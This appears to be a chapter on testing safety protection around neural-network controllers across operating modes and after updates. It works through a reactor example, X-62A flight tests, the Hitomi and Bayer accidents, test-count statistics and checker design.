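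Ruchkin and colleagues offer the best argument for relying on detectors. If a proof shows that the system is safe whenever certain assumptions hold, the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe. The logic is sound, but using it requires a complete list of assumptions and accurate probabilities. Their paper proposes a way to estimate those probabilities but reports no test of it.

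Salvi and colleagues tried to build a numerical safety case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. They multiplied three figures for each camera image:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a hazardous miss in the permitted conditions | 0.23 |
| Chance that a stopped car is ahead | 0.0022 |
| Chance that a miss causes a crash | 1 |

The product is 0.00051 per image, or about 18 crashes an hour at ten images a second. That estimate is far too high, because a crash in the example requires 14 misses in a row. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in 770 million, but this greatly understates the risk, because a car that is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next. The safety case does not measure how misses cluster, so it cannot be used to determine where the true crash rate lies between these estimates.

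Measured performance is another reason to prefer physical limits wherever they exist. The three landing monitors together caught 48% of errors, which roughly halves the risk, whereas a trip that fails one time in 100 reduces it a hundredfold. In the example reactor, the safety argument should therefore rely on the trips and the safe sets behind them. Detectors are still useful because they can reduce how often the trips have to act.

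Domain checks deserve more trust than the other detectors. A rule such as "no network control with cooling water above 14 °C" uses an independent instrument, and engineers can test it like any permissive. The statistical detectors often fail to trigger when the network is wrong, so they should only be able to add protection, as should the network's own estimate of the mode.

Operators will want to raise the thresholds of a detector that interrupts production. Zhou and colleagues warn that doing this merely to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. Changing a detector's threshold therefore needs the same approval as changing a trip's setpoint, with evidence that the alarms it would remove were false.

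## Testing protection in every mode and after every change

The example reactor now has nine modes, each with its own specified trips, recovery functions and interlocks. The engineers must still show that the real equipment meets the specification, and that it still does after the network, the plant or the operators change.

### The order of the tests

The tests should start with single parts and end with the worst combinations. This order helps testers find a sticking valve early, when it only delays the work by an afternoon, rather than during the last test, when it could burst the vessel.

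1. **Each monitor and each recovery function in each mode.** In production, a technician feeds the trip unit a signal equal to 174.5 °C and checks that the heater relay and the cooling valve both open. In maintenance, the same signal must leave the valve still.
2. **Each permitted transition in both directions.** Entering production turns off the 166 °C trip, and leaving production has to restore it. If a detector sticks high while a Westinghouse reactor is at power, nothing looks wrong until power falls and permissive P-6 fails to restore the source-range trip.
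3. **Faults during transitions.** At each step of each transition, engineers disconnect a thermometer, jam a valve or abandon the procedure. With 20 permitted transitions, five steps in each and six faults, that makes 600 tests.
4. **Loss and return of power.** The backup generator needs 15 seconds to start, so engineers cut the power for 1, 14 and 16 seconds, and then for an hour. When power returns, the heater must stay off, latched trips must stay latched, and the protection system must work out the mode again from its instruments.
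5. **Recovery from the worst permitted state.**

For step 5 in production, suppose the thermometer reads 2 °C low, the batch is warming by 2 °C a minute, and the power fails just as the reading reaches 174.5 °C. The batch is really at 176.5 °C. It gains 3 °C during the normal delay and 0.5 °C while the generator starts, so it should peak at 180 °C. With an accurate thermometer, a steady supply and a batch warming by 1 °C a minute, the peak would be only 176 °C. That easier test would still pass if the cooling took four minutes longer than it should.

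Nobody should run step 5 with a real reaction. The engineers can instead fill the vessel with a nonreactive oil and use a separate test heater to imitate the heat of the reaction after the main heater turns off.

### Proof, simulation, automated search and physical tests

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | No permitted input breaks a rule in a mathematical model | The model may be wrong |
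| Simulation | How the whole system behaves in thousands of chosen cases | It relies on a model too, and covers only the cases somebody runs |
| Automated search | Failures that nobody thought of testing | Finding none does not prove that there are none |
| Physical tests | Errors in the model, the wiring and the timing | They are slow and expensive, and some are too dangerous |

The checks for gaps and overlaps in a mode table are proofs, and so is NASA's switching rule for drones. Engineers rarely get to compare a proof with a full-sized aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did so with a safety filter called Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees. The share of the backup manoeuvre in the mixture is:

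**λ = e^(−βh)**

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup turn now, and β determines how late and how sharply the filter intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. When h reaches 0, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre replaces the pilot's command. The team proved that this mixture keeps a simplified model of the aircraft within the safe set.

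In September 2024, the team tested the filter on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on height, position and acceleration. The filter kept the aircraft above its minimum height and out of the forbidden airspace. But the acceleration exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, even though the command stayed within them. The model represented the aircraft's response as a simple lag that cannot overshoot, but the real response was more complicated. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit.

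Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, which is fair for height and position, but the acceleration exceeded its specified limit. They suggest adding a margin to the limit or using a better model. Simulations based on the same simplified model could not have revealed the overshoot.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a neural network controller with a related filter, using a more detailed model of the X-62A built from flight data. The test was only in simulation, so neither project flew a learned controller with its filter.

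Automated search looks for conditions in which a system fails instead of sampling ordinary ones. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the VerifAI toolkit to test an experimental Boeing system that follows a runway's centreline. They described a range of runway scenarios in a special programming language, and the toolkit ran them in a flight simulator to find ones in which the system failed. Retraining the network on the results removed several of the failures and improved its overall performance. The search has to be repeated after retraining, though, because the retrained network is a new controller.

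### How many tests are enough

Suppose the protection fails with probability p each time it has to act. The chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a perfect record only 5% likely:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If one of the tests fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

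| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 47 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |

If engineers find the cause of a failure and repair it, they have changed the system. Strictly, the count then starts again from zero.

Each test has to be a demand, meaning an occasion on which the protection must act, so a year of production in which the protection rarely has to act contributes almost nothing. Random sampling also yields few tests in rare modes. If start-up accounts for 1% of randomly sampled runs, collecting 3,000 start-up tests takes about 300,000 runs, or more than 270 years at three runs a day.

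The engineers should therefore choose how many tests each mode gets. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten start-ups, and even if all ten went well, the true failure rate in start-up could be as high as 26%. (The 3/n rule gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few tests.) Dividing the 1,000 tests equally among the ten rows of the reactor's coverage table gives each row 100, which lowers the bound to about 3% in every row if no test fails.

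The formula also requires the tests to be independent and representative. Opening the same valve 3,000 times in one week with cooling water at 8 °C is weak evidence that an old valve will open in August, when the water is warmer. Simulation can supply thousands of varied cases for the software, but the valve needs physical tests.

Two layers of protection can reduce the number of tests. If each layer passes 95 tests, each probably fails less than about one time in 32, and both fail together less than about one time in 1,000. This works only if the layers fail independently, and testing each layer separately cannot show that they do. Confidence in the combined figure is only about 90%, because either layer's bound could be wrong.

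### The taxiing aircraft

Cofer and his team tested their protection by giving it a bad network on purpose. In the afternoon, they ran a network trained on morning pictures, and at noon they ran one trained on afternoon pictures.

Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. One added up velocity readings from satellite navigation, one found the painted line with conventional image processing, and one added up accelerations. The system continually selected the monitor with the least uncertain estimate. It then predicted where the aircraft would be if it had to stop, and commanded normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on a runway. The team used formal specifications to generate the software that selected the monitor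 and the speed, with a proof that the software was correct.

In Cofer's examples, the monitors intervened and maintained safety. He gives no failure rates, so the examples show that the protection can handle a planted fault but not how reliably it does so.

In this design, the image-processing monitor resets the satellite-based one, and the better of these two provides the starting value for the third. An error in finding the painted line could therefore spread to all three, so engineers should test the transition by injecting such an error just before satellite navigation fails. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, and its result can help release the aircraft from a slow or halt command. This monitor needs stricter testing than one that can only add protection, because it can help remove a restriction.

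### The learned pilots of the X-62A

The X-62A also provides the best flight evidence for protection around learned controllers. Its safety system dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a safety trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that after a trip, things still seem to get worse for a moment and then slowly improve.

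The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that learned controllers flew the aircraft 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023, a learned controller flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) counts 21 test flights in the programme and says the safety pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights.

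This is encouraging but statistically weak. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, the 95% upper bound on the chance of needing the switch would be about 13% per flight. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the software daily, so the flights did not all test the same controller. A count of automatic safety trips would be more informative, because a trip can act before a pilot needs to, but Kohler does not give one.

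Later flights added more kinds of task. In autumn 2025, at least five learned controllers flew about six flights to practise evading simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that the crew took off manually, started the controller from a tablet, and took over again when the exercise ended or the controller exceeded its safety limits. One controller surprised the crew by banking right and pushing to turn left, instead of banking left and pulling, and the push lifted them out of their seats. The safety trips did not have to recognise this manoeuvre, because they check the aircraft's limits regardless of which manoeuvre the controller is attempting. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that in April 2026 a learned controller completed 27 interceptions of a real aircraft in eight flights, using live infrared data.

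All of this evidence concerns the middle of a flight, and test conditions can be narrow. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the plan for an earlier test, in which a network would join formation with another aircraft. The plan restricted the flight to daylight, clear weather, a fixed range of heights and part of the aircraft's normal flight envelope. A human pilot would fly to and from the test area.

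In the X-62A, a trained pilot in the cockpit is the last recovery function. An uncrewed aircraft with the same software and the same 200 limits would need something else to take over after a trip, and these flights provide no evidence of how well that would work.

### The Hitomi satellite

In 2016, Japan's space agency, JAXA, lost a satellite because its fallback mode had the wrong settings. The X-ray observatory Hitomi cost $273 million, and JAXA declared it lost two months after launch, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*. The failure developed in four steps:

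1. After a planned manoeuvre, the control system wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating. It used a reaction wheel, a motor-driven flywheel that turns the craft, to cancel the imaginary rotation, and so created a real one.
2. A star tracker, which finds the satellite's orientation from the stars, could have corrected the mistake, but the system was ignoring its data.
3. A magnetic device failed to slow the wheel, which sped up until it reached its limit.
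4. The satellite entered safe hold, its fallback mode, and fired thrusters to stop the spin. The thruster settings were wrong, so the satellite spun faster until its solar panels and other parts broke off.

Controllers had changed those settings on 28 February. Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* explains that the satellite had extended a 6-metre structure, which changed its mass distribution. This in effect created a new operating mode, and the recovery function needed new settings for it. But the reaction wheels normally controlled the satellite, so the error in the new settings could stay hidden until an emergency about four weeks later. Simulating a spinning satellite with those settings and checking whether the spin slowed would probably have exposed the error.

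Ground staff could have intervened earlier. Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory* reports that the designers had decided against an automatic switch to safe mode when the system rejected star-tracker data for a long time, because they wanted to avoid unnecessary safe holds. They relied on ground staff instead. Hitomi sent clear signs of trouble during three contacts over about four hours, but the staff had no instructions for a persistent warning. But an automatic switch might not have saved the satellite, because safe hold would have used the same wrong settings.

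### The Bayer CropScience explosion

On 28 August 2008, two workers died when Bayer CropScience restarted a unit that made the pesticide methomyl at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. During the long shutdown beforehand, the company had upgraded the unit's control system and replaced the residue treater, a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel.

While dealing with several equipment faults during the restart, the operators forgot to fill the treater with solvent before methomyl entered it. An interlock was designed to prevent this, but the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reported that it had been bypassed, as in earlier operations, and that managers knew of the practice. The concentrated methomyl began to react uncontrollably, and the vessel exploded.

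The investigators found that Bayer had not applied its standard safety review to the new control system before the restart. Nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment, and the operators had too little training on the new system, according to CSB's *Safety Digest*. Bayer also had not reviewed and approved the unit's operating procedures before start-up, according to a later CSB document.

Bypassing the interlock was an old habit, so testing only the new control system would not have ended it, but testing the interlock in start-up might have. Before methomyl entered the unit, a technician could have tried to open the feed to an empty treater and seen from the valve's response that the interlock was off. CSB's *Bayer CropScience Pesticide Waste Tank Explosion* (2011) recommends that Bayer's procedures cover all operating modes, including temporary and emergency operations.

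### Replacing the learned controller

Developers may retrain a network every week, and repeating the whole safety argument each time would be impractical. According to Cofer, ASTM F3269 aims for protection good enough that the US Federal Aviation Administration would let a drone's maker change the complex function and its associated equipment and sensors without recertifying the vehicle. Test flights of the X-62A already work in a similar way. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety trips with letting engineers update a learned controller and fly it again within hours.

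Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when such a replacement is safe. Their "generator" is whatever proposes the commands, such as a neural network. Apart from a technical condition, they require three things:

- **No bypass.** Every command from the network goes through the checker, and nothing that the network reports can loosen the check.
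- **A design-time certificate.** Engineers have shown that the approved commands and the recovery function keep the plant within its limits whichever network is in use, except with a small probability η.
- **A sound set.** The checker works out a whole set of allowed commands. At step t, the probability that this set contains even one dangerous command is at most α_t.

The probability of breaking a limit in T steps is then at most:

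**α₁ + α₂ + ... + α_T + η**

This bound holds for any network, including an adversarial one with access to the true state of the plant. A worse network triggers the recovery function more often but does not change the bound.

Wan and colleagues warn that a common way of checking commands violates the third condition. Many checkers test each proposed command separately, with a small chance α of approving a dangerous one. Suppose the example reactor's batch is so hot that every heating command is dangerous, and the checker wrongly approves 5% of such commands. If the network tries again after each refusal, the probability that a dangerous command gets through in k tries is:

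**1 − (1 − α)ᵏ**

If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% in ten tries and 92% in 50. This can happen even if the network is not adversarial, because retrying is a normal way to use a planner. If the checker makes the same error on every try, retrying adds no risk.

The remedy is to decide which commands are allowed before checking any proposal. Suppose the thermometer reads 166 °C and is accurate to within 2 °C, so the batch is between 164 and 168 °C. The reactor's safety filter allows warming of 0.6 °C a minute at 164 °C but only 0.2 °C a minute at 168 °C. The checker therefore allows only heater settings that warm the batch by at most 0.2 °C a minute, however many higher settings the network proposes. If the filter's model is right, a dangerous command can get through only when the true temperature is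 outside the range.

Small risks still add up over time. If the chance of an unsound set is one in a million at each check, and the checker runs once a minute for 8,000 hours, the bound on the chance of at least one unsound set reaches 48%. Wan and colleagues recommend a measurement guarantee that covers the whole period at once and a deterministic calculation of the allowed set.

They also prove that some uncertainty is beyond any checker:

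**α + β + δ ≥ 1**

Here α is the chance of allowing a command when it is dangerous, β is the chance of refusing it when it is safe, and δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations. In charged standby, a batch with a hot layer above the thermometer may give the same readings as a well-mixed batch, which makes δ zero. A checker that allows a command in 90% of the safe cases must then allow it in at least 90% of the dangerous ones. The engineers must either add another thermometer or allow only commands that are safe in both situations.

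The theory supports the goal of F3269 for new weights, but less so for new sensors, which can change the information available to the checker. It also covers only one checker on one path to the plant, whereas the reactor has separate protection on its heater, feed and cooling valve. Wan and colleagues report no experiments.

The certificate is the hardest condition to meet because it must hold for every possible network. Real valves and relays sometimes fail when needed, so if a retrained network triggers trips more often, dangerous excursions will also get past the protection more often, even if the protection is unchanged. Engineers can therefore keep the existing proof of the protection after an update, but they still have to check how often the new network triggers it.

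Risk also accumulates over repeated updates. Zhou and colleagues point out that a risk bound for one round of changes does not cover the system's lifetime. If each of 50 updates carries a risk of up to one in 1,000, the total could be as high as 5%.

### Changes that reopen the mode list

Many changes affect more than the network's weights. Some create a mode that nobody has listed, or make an old safe set wrong:

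| Change | What the engineers have to redo |
|---|---|
| New weights, with the same inputs, outputs and permitted conditions | Tests of warm-up and handover, the detectors' thresholds, and the rate of interventions in each mode |
| A new sensor or output for the network | The search for bypasses, and the mode list |
| A new recipe, heater or vessel | The mode list, safe sets and setpoints |
| New settings in a monitor or recovery function | Every test of that function, in every mode that uses it |
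| A new control system or operator's panel | Every transition test, the procedures and the training |
| A new habit, such as leaving batches in the vessel overnight | The mode list |

The change in the last row is the easiest to miss, because habits can change without an engineer's approval. The first row also needs some care. Zhou and colleagues note that retraining can change which states a robot visits and the internal values that some detectors measure, so a threshold set for the old network may be wrong for the new one. Restoring the old weights does not always help, since it cannot repair a worn part.

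### Records that show protection wearing thin

Operating records can reveal a problem before an accident does, provided they are kept separately for each mode. The reactor's engineers should watch for:

- more interventions per hour in any mode
- higher peak temperatures after recovery starts
- slower valves, or trips that drift further between tests
- more hours in bypass
- more time in the "unlisted" mode

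A slower valve reduces the margin in the setpoint. Each extra 15 seconds of delay adds 0.5 °C to the worst-case peak in production and 2 °C in start-up.

The records should include both the commands the network proposed and those that reached the plant. Zhou and colleagues warn that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe controller. If the safety filter cuts the heating 50 times a day, the temperature chart may look perfect while the network gets steadily worse.

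A rise in interventions may also be due to chance. If a mode averages two interventions a month, six or more will occur in about 1.7% of months, assuming they happen independently. Over a year, the chance of at least one such month is about 18%. One such month is therefore a reason to look at the individual events, and two in a row are strong evidence that something has changed.

A fall to zero needs investigating too, because the record looks the same whether the network is working perfectly or the monitor has failed. A technician can tell which by feeding the monitor a false high reading and checking that it acts.
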